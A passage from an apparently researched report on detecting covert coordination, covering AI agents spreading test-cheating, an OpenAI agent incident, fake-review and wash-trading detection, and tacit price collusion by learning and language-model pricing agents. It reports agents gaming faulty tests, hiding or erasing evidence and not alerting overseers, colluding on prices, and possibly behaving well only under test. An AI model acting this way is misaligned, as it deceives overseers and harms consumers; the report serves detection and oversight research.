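The habit did not last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents that moved on to a second problem followed the rule. In another experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record was empty. A new agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39 percent of the time, so most of the effect depended on the agent's own memory of the earlier problem.

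A detector of copied text might have missed this spread, because in the experiment where Vaid checked, every cheating agent had written its own code. The order of events was better evidence, since cheating appeared first near the planted agent and then moved outward. To see that pattern on a real platform, an investigator would need to know what each agent had read and when. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They therefore do not show how often such a spread would begin by itself or whether it would happen with reviews or political posts.

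### Could agents hide a goal of their own?

OpenAI's agents have hidden what they were doing. In July 2026, a group of them used another unauthorized message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face. Staff from Redwood Research and METR, two nonprofits that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of about 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. The agents worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate or to erase the evidence. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", which suggests that imitation contributed here too.

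The agents concealed their methods, but their apparent goal was to succeed at tasks OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the behavior as reward hacking and excessive persistence. The tasks behind the wiki incident were ordinary web searches, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, so agents do not need a harmful assignment to start deceiving people.

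No incident described here shows agents with different owners sharing a lasting goal that nobody gave them and hiding it while they cooperate, and the possibility remains conjecture. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed far more serious cases or chosen not to report them.

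If training produced such a goal, every copy of the model might have it, and the copies could act on it without exchanging messages. One of the tests in the kettle example would then mislead an investigator, because new copies of the model would choose the same kettle in isolation and the investigator would conclude that the agents were merely reacting alike to the same products. To detect a shared preference, the investigator would have to compare the agents with other models or with people.

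Suppose shopping agents slightly favored sellers that used the same model they did. Each choice might look reasonable on its own. An investigator could show agents identical offers, change only which model the seller appeared to use, and repeat this thousands of times. A consistent difference would reveal the preference but not its cause, which could be a goal the agents were hiding or a bias from their training data that they couldn't notice. The preference would be more suspicious if it disappeared whenever the agents had reason to think someone was testing them.

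Ghanem proves that a detector relying on behavior alone cannot have a recall above α + √(ε/2), where α is its false-positive rate and ε measures how far the colluding agents' behavior departs from innocent behavior. With α at 1 percent and ε at 0.005, it would catch at most 6 percent of cases of collusion. Watching for longer helps against agents that keep acting on a hidden goal, because small departures add up over many decisions, but not against agents that behave normally until the one occasion that matters.

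## How do marketplaces and financial markets find accounts that secretly act together?

Covert activity in marketplaces and financial markets costs money, which gives investigators evidence that social media companies rarely have. A fake social media account can post opinions for almost nothing, but a fake customer has to buy something and a fake trader has to put up capital. These payments leave records, and the scheme must eventually earn more than it costs.

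Suppose a seller recruits 50 people to buy a $20 product, review it and collect a refund. The seller pays $1,000 in refunds and receives $850 from the marketplace after a 15 percent fee. If each item costs $8 to make, the campaign's net cost is $550. An ordinary sale earns the seller $9, so the reviews must bring in at least 62 extra sales for the campaign to make a profit.

The need for profit limits how well a seller can hide. A seller who bought two reviews a year would be very hard to detect but would gain almost nothing. A government, by contrast, can spread propaganda slowly for years without a financial return.

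### Products that share reviewers

Many sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes adding a commission. The purchase looks genuine to Amazon, which doesn't see the refund, and PayPal doesn't see the review that the payment is for.

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, used these groups to identify products whose sellers had bought reviews. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants randomly picked about 1,500 products from the sellers' requests. For comparison, the researchers added 2,714 competing products that often appeared in the same search results. Some of the competing sellers may have bought reviews elsewhere, but the labels are still much better than most in this field because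 the researchers saw sellers ask for reviews.

The researchers linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. Sellers who buy reviews depend on a fairly small pool of people, so their products share reviewers more often. In a category with 6.1 million reviewers, two honest products with 200 randomly selected reviewers each would share 0.007 reviewers on average. Two products with 50 bought reviews each, all from the same group of 16,000 people, would share about 0.16, or 24 times as many. Most pairs would still have no reviewers in common, but 100 such products would have about 770 overlaps among them.

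The researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the products and tested it on the rest, using different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | AUC | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.89 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 0.87 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 0.86 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.59 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All of these | 0.93 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

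Shared reviewers were the best single kind of evidence for identifying review buyers, but they also led to more false accusations than text did. Even the combined classifier is too inaccurate for automatic bans. If sellers had bought reviews for 5 percent of the products on a marketplace, only about 27 percent of the products the classifier flagged would be among them.

The main strength of this evidence is that sellers can't easily change it. They can use a language model to vary the wording of reviews, but they still need reviewers. An operator with 160,000 accounts instead of 16,000 would reduce the overlap tenfold, but each account would need a payment method and somewhere to receive goods.

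He, Hollenbeck and colleagues also tried to find buyers without labels. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters, and two clusters with 3.4 percent of the products contained about 70 percent of the suspected buyers. This evidence is weaker than it appears because they identified the suspects with their own classifier, which relied heavily on the same network data used to form the clusters.

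In a newer study, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) checked their results against independently observed recruitment. Their method recovered 92.2 percent of known recruited reviewers from public data. Of the 100 review bursts it ranked most suspicious, 87 belonged to products seen in the Facebook groups. They estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases on Amazon belongs to a recruitment network. That estimate is less certain than the other two results, because a method that finds nearly all recruited reviewers can also flag many honest ones.

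Genuine customers' reviews can also help expose fake ones later. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. Most of the products were therefore probably poor, and shoppers had bought them on false information. This pattern can help a platform confirm its suspicions, but it appears too late to protect those shoppers.

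Banning every suspected seller would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their rivals. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues suggest ranking suspected products lower in search results instead. Mistakes would then do less harm, although dishonest sellers could still use the penalty against rivals.

### Reviews written by language models

Detectors for AI-written reviews increasingly use both a review's text and its links to other reviews. *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called FraudSquad. It links two reviews if they are by the same user, or if they are of the same product and have the same star rating or come from the same month. A small language model turns each review's text into numbers, and a neural network combines these with information from the linked reviews.

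To test FraudSquad, the researchers had three open-weight models each write 2,500 positive reviews for 500 poorly rated products. They inserted each set into about 87,000 real Amazon reviews from 2022. They simulated a fraudster who had taken over real users' accounts and posted only two fake reviews from each. FraudSquad learned from 1 percent of the labels and then flagged the most suspicious 3 percent of reviews.

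| Reviews or posts to find | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written Amazon reviews, three sets | 89–92% | 96–99% |
| Human-written spam on Yelp | 34% | 38% |
| Human-written promotion on a Chinese question site | 99.9% | 88% |

FraudSquad did almost as well on the Chinese site, so these results do not show that AI-written spam is easier to catch than human spam. A more likely explanation for the differences is that some campaigns are more regular than others. In the simulation, every target received five five-star reviews from one model within five days of its first real review. The Yelp labels also came from the company's own filter, whose decisions may be hard to reproduce.

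The genuine reviews dated from 2022, when few customers wrote with AI. FraudSquad could therefore have succeeded partly by recognizing AI-written text, but that approach would now flag many honest reviewers. A better test would include reviews from genuine customers who used the same models as the fraudster.

Detectors can also use timing. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) combines text, the network of users and products, and the intervals between a user's actions. It tests the resulting detector on five kinds of shilling, the use of fake profiles to push a product up in recommendations. The detector's mean F1 was 0.87 across four datasets. Against one attack that used language-model agents, it scored 10.9 percentage points higher than the best text-only detector.

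### Trades that change nothing

Wash trading is buying and selling that creates the appearance of activity without a real change in anyone's position. It is illegal in US securities and futures markets. In the simplest case a trader is on both sides of the deal, but several accounts can hide this better. Suppose accounts A, B and C have one owner, and A holds 100 units of an asset:

| Trade | A holds | B holds | C holds | Total volume |
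|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A sells 100 to B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B sells 100 to C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| C sells 100 to A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The market reports a volume of 300, but every account holds what it held at the start. If all three trades were at the same price, the owner has lost only the fees. Repeating the circle of trades 100 times would raise the volume to 30,000 without any more capital.

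Spoofing uses orders instead of completed trades. The trader places orders they intend to cancel before anyone accepts them, which makes supply or demand look greater than it is. Someone who wants to sell 100 shares might use a second account to place buy orders for 10,000 shares just below the market price. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The spoofer then sells to them from the first account and cancels the orders on the second.

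If the two accounts are at different brokers, each broker sees only half of the scheme. An exchange sees both sets of orders but may not know who the final customers are. Regulators can combine the records. US regulators designed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock and options orders, so that a customer has the same identifier at every broker. In US futures markets, brokers must report who owns and who controls large accounts.

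Looking for a common identifier doesn't help if friends or hired traders hold the accounts, so investigators have to compare behavior. Suppose one account cancels its large orders within a second of another account's sale on 10 of 20 occasions. If chance alone would produce such a match 5 percent of the time, the probability of 10 or more matches is about one in 90 million. But two legitimate trading programs may both react to the same price change, so the timing alone doesn't prove a link or an intention to deceive. Bank transfers, shared devices and messages between the traders are better evidence of a link.

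### Finding closed groups on a public exchange

On Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, anyone can see every completed trade but not who owns the accounts. The accounts are cryptocurrency wallets, and one person can open thousands of them. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the public trade records to look for groups of accounts that trade mostly among themselves.

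Their method starts from the fact that wash traders usually close their positions quickly, to free the money for another round. Honest traders also do this, so the method considers whom they trade with. It repeatedly updates each account's score until the scores settle:

*x* = ½ × (*x*₀ + *y*)

Here *x*₀ is the share of the account's trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once, and *y* is the volume-weighted average score of the accounts it traded with. In the three-account circle, every account closes positions and trades only with others that do, so all three scores are 1. An honest day trader might also have an *x*₀ of 1, but if her *y* is 0.4, her score is 0.7.

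The method flags a trade if both accounts score above a cutoff, which ranges from 0.8 to 0.99 depending on the market. Trading occasionally with outsiders does little to disguise a group. If the group did a tenth of its trading with outsiders who score 0.4, its members would still score about 0.95. To lower their scores to 0.8, they would have to do half of their trading with outsiders, and they could lose money on each of those trades.

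Even so, the method misses some groups. An account named monasa bought about 15,000 shares in a market on Germany's next government, then sold and bought back 12,000 of them 280 times. It traded 6.7 million shares this way, keeping at least 3,000 throughout, and then sold its whole position over nine days. The method did not flag these trades, but the group was detectable from account histories. Monasa traded this way with 1,811 accounts across two markets, all created within the same 18 minutes.

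A detector that looks for only one pattern would miss even more. Sirolly and colleagues found that quick three-account trades made up only 0.34 percent of the shares traded on Polymarket. Other groups used long chains, including one in which 16 accounts passed the same 95 shares along 985 times.

### How much of the trading is fake?

Sirolly and colleagues flagged 24.2 percent of all shares traded on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025 as suspected wash trading. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025 and rose again to about 20 percent in early October. Wash trading cost little at the time because the exchange charged no trading fees and did not verify identities. It also might pay well, because many users expected the exchange to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency.

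No one knows which trades were fake, but data the method did not use support its results. Among accounts that closed positions, 44 percent of those with high scores typically did so in under a minute, compared with 6 percent of those with low scores. One group of 200 accounts, all with names beginning with "MAY", traded more than 116 million shares and together lost $57.86, and independent gamblers would be unlikely to come so close to breaking even.

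The method can also miss wash trading in busy markets. It found none in the three largest markets, all on the 2024 US presidential election and its aftermath, because no cutoff separated a closed group of accounts clearly enough from the rest. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that about a third of the trading in the presidential market was fake.

Among other studies of Polymarket, *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies the same scoring method, but only to the markets it examines. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) instead looks for accounts that trade with themselves and for pairs that swap sides within a few minutes. These tests would miss the three-account circle, and the paper describes its result as a lower bound.

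*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) instead measures how concentrated an account's trading is. It squares the share of trading done with each partner, adds the squares, and excludes accounts that reach 0.5. Each member of the circle trades equally with two others, which gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so all of them are excluded. If the circle had a fourth member and spread its trading evenly, each account would score 0.33 and none would be excluded. The measure also excludes a newcomer who has made only one purchase, because trading with a single partner gives a score of 1.

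| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | Trades within closed groups, whole exchange | 24.2% of shares |
| *Whether Is Not When* | Trades within closed groups, selected markets | 13.8% of shares |
| *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* | Accounts with few trading partners | 17.7% of accounts, 3.9% of money paid |
| *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* | Self-trades and quick reversals between pairs | Median of 0.97% per market |

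The studies disagree partly because some count shares and others count money. Shares in an unlikely outcome can cost a tenth of a cent, so $100 buys 100,000 of them. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election had a volume of 326.5 million shares but only $2.6 million. Sirolly and colleagues flagged 98.5 percent of that volume. A ranking by shares traded would have made this market look like one of the most popular on the site.

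Outsiders know even less about centralized cryptocurrency exchanges, which keep account records private. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) explains that researchers studying these exchanges must rely on statistical irregularities and can't identify individual wash trades. An earlier study by Cong and colleagues used such irregularities to estimate that wash trading averaged more than 70 percent of reported volume on unregulated exchanges. An exchange may itself want to inflate its reported volume, since high volume improves its ranking and attracts customers.

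### Scam accounts and their suppliers

Fraud networks often divide work among specialists. One group creates accounts, another uses them, and others register web domains or build an audience. Meta argues that this makes the networks more resilient but also easier to detect, because each handoff gives investigators something to check. For example, when a supplier sells an account, the buyer usually logs in from a different device.

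The 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan described earlier probably belonged to such a supplier, though Meta could not rule out that their creators also planned to use them.

Scammers also need domains before they can reach a victim. In Taiwan, they imitated the parcel-delivery pages of well-known convenience stores and registered slightly altered domains as fast as others blocked the old ones. Meta compared new domain registrations with the patterns associated with those brands to identify such domains before anyone used them on its services. It blocked more than 10,000 domains and, by tracing who promoted them, found thousands of related accounts and other assets.

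Payment links can connect accounts that otherwise have little contact. A network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, posed as charities and animal rescuers. The accounts posted distressing videos and sent donors to outside payment services through a link in each profile. Some accounts used the same animals or footage. Donors expected nothing in return, so many never realized they had lost money and had no reason to complain. Meta now looks for the combination of donation requests, outside payment links and signs of coordination.

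The outside leads in Meta's cases were email addresses, advertising accounts and domain registrations. The report describes no case that began with a bank's payment records, but financial companies helped at a later stage. During a joint operation in May 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million tied to scam networks, which Meta could not have done by deleting accounts.

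### Are AI agents running these schemes?

There is little public evidence of AI agents running a marketplace or trading scheme from start to finish. Meta reports that scammers use AI to create profiles, pictures and messages in many languages, and increasingly to generate lookalike domains. People still have to set up a convincing business that can accept payments, and then move and launder the money.

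Agents have played a larger part in stealing data that fraudsters can use. Anthropic describes an intrusion in which agents did nearly all the work and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours. Another operator in the same criminal collective used Claude while developing an online shop for stolen payment cards. These agents supported fraud but did not pose as independent customers or traders.

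The Polymarket records do not show whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent controlled an account. The "MAY" accounts traded the same shares back and forth every 10 to 30 seconds, which a short script could do. A capable agent would be more useful for noticing which accounts the exchange had blocked and changing how the others traded.

Covert coordination is also poorly documented in marketplaces where agents both buy and sell. A false reputation could be very cheap to build there. If a seller's own agents bought its $20 digital product and the marketplace charged a 2 percent fee, each sham sale would cost the seller 40 cents, compared with $11 for each recruited review in the earlier example. At that rate, 200 verified purchases would cost $80.

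A marketplace could look for buyers and sellers that deal mainly with one another, as researchers did on Polymarket. But honest agents built on the same model might also prefer the same few sellers and form a similar cluster. Researchers could measure how often a detector confuses honest clusters with colluding ones by running a simulated market with only honest agents, then repeating it with a secret group that uses the same model.

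## Can collusion between pricing agents be detected when they exchange no messages?

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, as the five shops' pricing agents did in the earlier example. An investigator then has little to examine except prices, sales and costs, and honest sellers can produce similar figures.

### Why undercutting may not pay

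Suppose two sellers sell similar products that each cost $1 to make, and both set a new price every day. The numbers below follow from the demand formula used in the two best-known experiments on pricing agents. If each seller charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both end up at $1.47. This competitive price is above cost because some customers prefer one product to the other. If one company owned both products, it would charge $1.92 for each, the joint-profit price.

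| Prices | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41.17 | $20.08 |

When both charge $1.92, A can earn an extra $7.42 in a day by cutting its price to $1.66, its most profitable price if B does not react. But if B then cuts its price to $1.47, A can do no better than match it, and earns $11.46 a day less than when both charged $1.92. A single day of competitive prices therefore costs A more than it gained from a day of undercutting B.

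If B never raised its price again, undercutting would be a mistake for any seller that values a dollar tomorrow at more than

(41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.29) = 0.39

dollars today. Almost every business is more patient than that. The threat of punishment is enough to keep both prices at $1.92, and neither seller has to state it.

### Algorithms that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple software could discover this strategy by itself. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each action seems in each situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each period, the program updated one entry:

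new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ, the present value of a dollar received one period later, was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less and less over time. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

The two programs earned 70 to 90 percent of the possible gain from collusion, which is the difference between the competitive profit of $22.29 and the fully collusive profit of $33.75. The share was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

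The programs could also have priced high because they had learned badly and were missing a chance to undercut. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95 percent of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, priced almost competitively.

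With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to learn, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites one reexamination that found too little evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude, and another study that attributed seemingly collusive prices to the programs experimenting too little.

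### Language models need no training period

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same market. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents were instructed to maximize long-run profit, and the instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation. Within 300 periods the agents were charging well above the competitive price.

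Small differences in the instructions had a large effect. Agents told not to "take actions which undermine profitability" earned close to the joint maximum, while agents reminded that pricing below a competitor usually sells more charged about $1.69 on average. A shopkeeper could write either instruction without thinking of collusion.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers returned to earlier points in the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about four cents on average, and it fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting instead. Concerns about a price war in the agents' notes were therefore one cause of the high prices.

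Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.19, or 43 percent of the possible gain. GPT-5.2 colluded less successfully than GPT-4 had, but still did not compete fully. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept prices above the competitive level in markets with three sellers, while most of the small open models tested did not.

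These experiments mostly used identical agents. Real competitors may use different models, data and goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had instructions to maximize long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
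| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Mixing language models with Q-learning prevented a stable arrangement, but customers still paid 8 percent more than under competition, even though Keppo and colleagues conclude that the mix disrupts collusion entirely.

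How a company connects the model to its shop also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. In such a market, most standard learning programs end up charging little more than cost. Language-model agents that set a price every period, with a full record of rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of past results, and updated a set of price probabilities every 25 periods, moved toward competitive prices. An auditor who checked only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

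### Evidence from German gas stations

The best field evidence predates language-model agents. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in each station's pricing. About 30 percent of stations changed their pricing in several respects within a four-week period, most of them in mid-2017.

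Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. For example, a station might buy the software because its manager is ambitious, and an ambitious manager might raise margins anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from decisions made at its brand's headquarters, which are less likely to be responses to conditions at that one station.

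Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, only at stations with local competitors. If the software had raised margins just by better predicting what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained as well. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues looked at places with exactly two stations and found no change in margins when one station adopted the software and a 28 percent increase when both did.

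The price drivers paid rose by much less than 28 percent. If a station made eight cents on a liter that sold for €1.40, a 28 percent increase in that margin would add about two cents, or 1.6 percent of the price.

This pattern would be expected if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. It does not prove that they had, because the researchers inferred who used the software and could not see how it worked. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, wrote more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition".

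### What can an investigator test?

A statistical screen searches market data for prices that are unusually high or steady. Colluding sellers often keep prices steady because a small change could look like the start of a price war. Competition authorities already use screens. MLex reports that, according to an EU official, a large-scale examination of pricing algorithms had found some red flags. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) screens for algorithmic collusion, according to Conventus Law.

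Price levels are hard to interpret without knowing costs. In the two-seller market, $1.92 is the price that maximizes joint profit if each unit costs $1, but it is also the competitive price if each unit costs $1.53. Screening for steady prices is no more reliable, because it would miss prices that move in cycles, which Calvano and colleagues found in more than a third of the sessions they examined in detail. It would also miss a pattern that Bichler and colleagues saw, in which one agent set a high price and its rival regularly undercut it, and prices could stay above cost throughout.

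Investigators can also compare a seller's prices before and after it adopts software, as in the gasoline study. This controls for fixed traits of the seller, such as its location. But the seller might also change owners or suppliers that month, and sellers that have used an agent since they opened have no earlier prices to compare. The change in pricing habits also shows only that the seller probably adopted software, while the evidence of weaker competition in Germany came from comparing stations with and without rivals.

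Forcing one program to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, comes closer to testing for collusion itself. Yet a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does, so the investigator has to show that the responding cut was deeper than self-interest would explain. In one typical case, both programs were charging $1.78 before one had to cut to $1.74. The most profitable short-run reply would have been about $1.59, but the other program cut to about $1.54. That five-cent difference is clear in a simulation with fixed demand, but daily fluctuations in a real shop could easily hide it.

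A regulator would also need a seller's permission, or legal power, to interfere with its prices. It could instead test a copy of the agent on invented market data. Hartline, Long and Zhang point out that such tests can cover only a tiny part of what an agent might encounter, and that a program could behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

Language models write a lot about their reasoning, but these explanations seem to be of limited use for detecting collusion. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans that Fish and colleagues collected mentioned a price war. *Faithful yet Collusive* found no clear relation between how well models' stated reasoning matched their behavior and how much they colluded. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behavior most closely, yet it had the second-highest level of collusion.

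### Auditing whether a price serves the seller

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that needs neither the agent's code nor its reasoning. It asks whether a seller could have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another, taking its rivals' prices as they were. For each price *p* that the seller used, the auditor finds the alternative *p*′ with the largest

(1/*T*) × the sum of (profit at *p*′ − profit at *p*) over the days when the seller charged *p*

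where *T* is the total number of days. Adding up these amounts for all the prices gives the seller's calibrated regret. If both sellers in the example always charge $1.92, each has a regret of $7.42 a day, because $1.66 would have earned that much more. At $1.47 the regret is zero. A competitive seller should have low regret once it has had time to learn, and a colluding seller should not.

The audit works on one seller at a time, so an honest company can pass whatever its rivals do. Sellers can also respond to the same information and still pass. Hotels that all raise prices on busy weekdays would pass, for example, because each is doing what suits it best.

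The auditor has to know what the seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. In the original design, the agent occasionally tries every price, at random and with a known probability. If it charges $1.66 on 5 percent of days, the auditor counts each sale at that price 20 times to estimate what would have happened had it always charged $1.66. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price. For untested prices, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, and the seller passes only if that figure is low.

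Unknown costs are a more serious weakness. If the auditor accepts that a unit might cost $1.53, the two sellers charging $1.92 pass with zero regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that Q-learning programs failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs precisely but passed when it allowed a range of costs extending far above the true one. Invoices could narrow the range for a shop that resells goods, but the cost of one more hotel guest or airline passenger is much harder to determine.

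A simpler audit would check only whether the seller could have earned more with one fixed price throughout. The same paper shows that this audit would miss some collusion, because a rival can steer certain learning programs into charging high prices while both sellers pass.

By design, the calculation excludes how rivals would react to a lower price. A seller that keeps its price at $1.92 only because it fears a price war will therefore fail the test, even though a human manager could lawfully reason the same way.

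### Competition law usually requires an agreement

The US Supreme Court said in a 1993 case, which Hartline and colleagues cite, that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". Courts have been reluctant to change this because they cannot easily order a company to ignore how its competitors will respond. To prove a conspiracy from parallel prices, a plaintiff needs further evidence that the companies did not act independently.

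Enforcement has therefore concentrated on software that shares information between competitors. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and settled in November 2025. Glad, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, described the terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement does not ban pricing algorithms.

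Courts have disagreed about similar software. In December 2024 a court in Seattle let a price-fixing claim against the rental software company Yardi go ahead. Other courts dismissed two cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves.

Glad suggested that a language model could also link competitors illegally if they gave it confidential data, knowing the data would shape the prices it recommended to their rivals. He added that every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log, which could help prosecutors prove such an arrangement. But the agents in the experiments saw only prices that any seller could observe. If an agent wrote in its log that it wanted to avoid a price war, the log would explain its prices without showing that anyone had agreed to them. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*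 notes that US courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, goes somewhat further. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* explains that the law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. Alston & Bird (2025) note that this includes public data. Two shops whose agents run on the same model and read each other's prices might meet that definition. But the law prohibits using such an algorithm only when the use is part of a conspiracy or similar arrangement, or when someone is coerced into following its recommendations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025) says the bill clarifies that using a shared algorithm to further a price-fixing conspiracy is illegal. The law also makes it easier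 to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

EU and UK law prohibits not only agreements but also "concerted practices", which are looser forms of coordination (Morgan Lewis, *Algorithmic Pricing Emerges as Enforcement Priority for EU & UK Antitrust Regulators*, 2025). In the 2016 Eturas case, the EU's highest court found that limits built into a travel booking platform could form part of a concerted practice (Freshfields, *EU steps up on algorithmic pricing cartels*). But EU law lets companies adapt independently to what they see their competitors do, so agents that only watch public prices are hard to fit into this category too.

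Enforcement in Europe is at an early stage. In March 2026, the CMA opened an investigation into whether three hotel chains had shared sensitive information through a data analytics company. At about the same time, Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on Algorithmic Pricing Starts to Bite in Europe* reported that the European Commission had several confidential investigations under way.

Hartline and colleagues would require every seller that uses a pricing algorithm to pass their audit, so that no one would need to prove an agreement. Some conduct that is legal for people would then be illegal for software. The justification is that software can easily record the necessary data and change its prices, whereas a court cannot inspect a manager's thoughts.

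### How common is it outside the laboratory?

Perkins Coie's *Recent Algorithmic Pricing Developments UK and EU* reports that the competition authorities of the G7 countries have brought only a limited number of algorithmic pricing cases, mostly about traditional kinds of harm. This is weak evidence that collusion without messages is rare, because authorities have little reason to bring a case about conduct that is usually legal, and they would find it hard to prove.

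Pricing software may also increase competition. It can lower rents faster in a downturn, and better forecasts may tempt members of a cartel to undercut it when they expect high demand (reviewed in Fisher, 2025). Keppo and colleagues also found that collusion between language models often weakens when sellers differ, as most real competitors do.

The gasoline study, by contrast, found higher margins in a real market with many different owners. Language-model agents could spread the problem further because they need no long training period. Companies have begun to use generative AI to set prices, including Delta Air Lines for some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that these uses are too recent for large-scale public data to be available. There is good evidence that language-model agents can collude tacitly in simulations, but none yet on how often they do so in real markets.

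If the German pattern holds elsewhere, average margins could rise little while few stations use pricing software, then much more as adoption spreads. Suppose 30 percent of stations use the software and adopt it independently. Both stations use it in only 9 percent of two-station markets, so a 28 percent increase in margins there raises the average across all two-station markets by about 2.5 percent. If 80 percent of stations use it, both do in 64 percent of these markets, and the average margin rises by about 18 percent. The increase would be smaller if programs from different suppliers failed to coordinate.

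## What can model providers and identity checks add?

A covert operation leaves evidence with several companies and in public, and nobody sees all of it. A social media company may know that forty accounts share a device, but not what instructions produced their posts. The company that supplies the language model may have a record of those instructions but not know who read the posts.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
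|---|---|---|
| Social media platform or marketplace | Its own accounts, their devices and internet addresses, their posts and the ads they buy | The prompts behind the posts, and the operator's accounts elsewhere |
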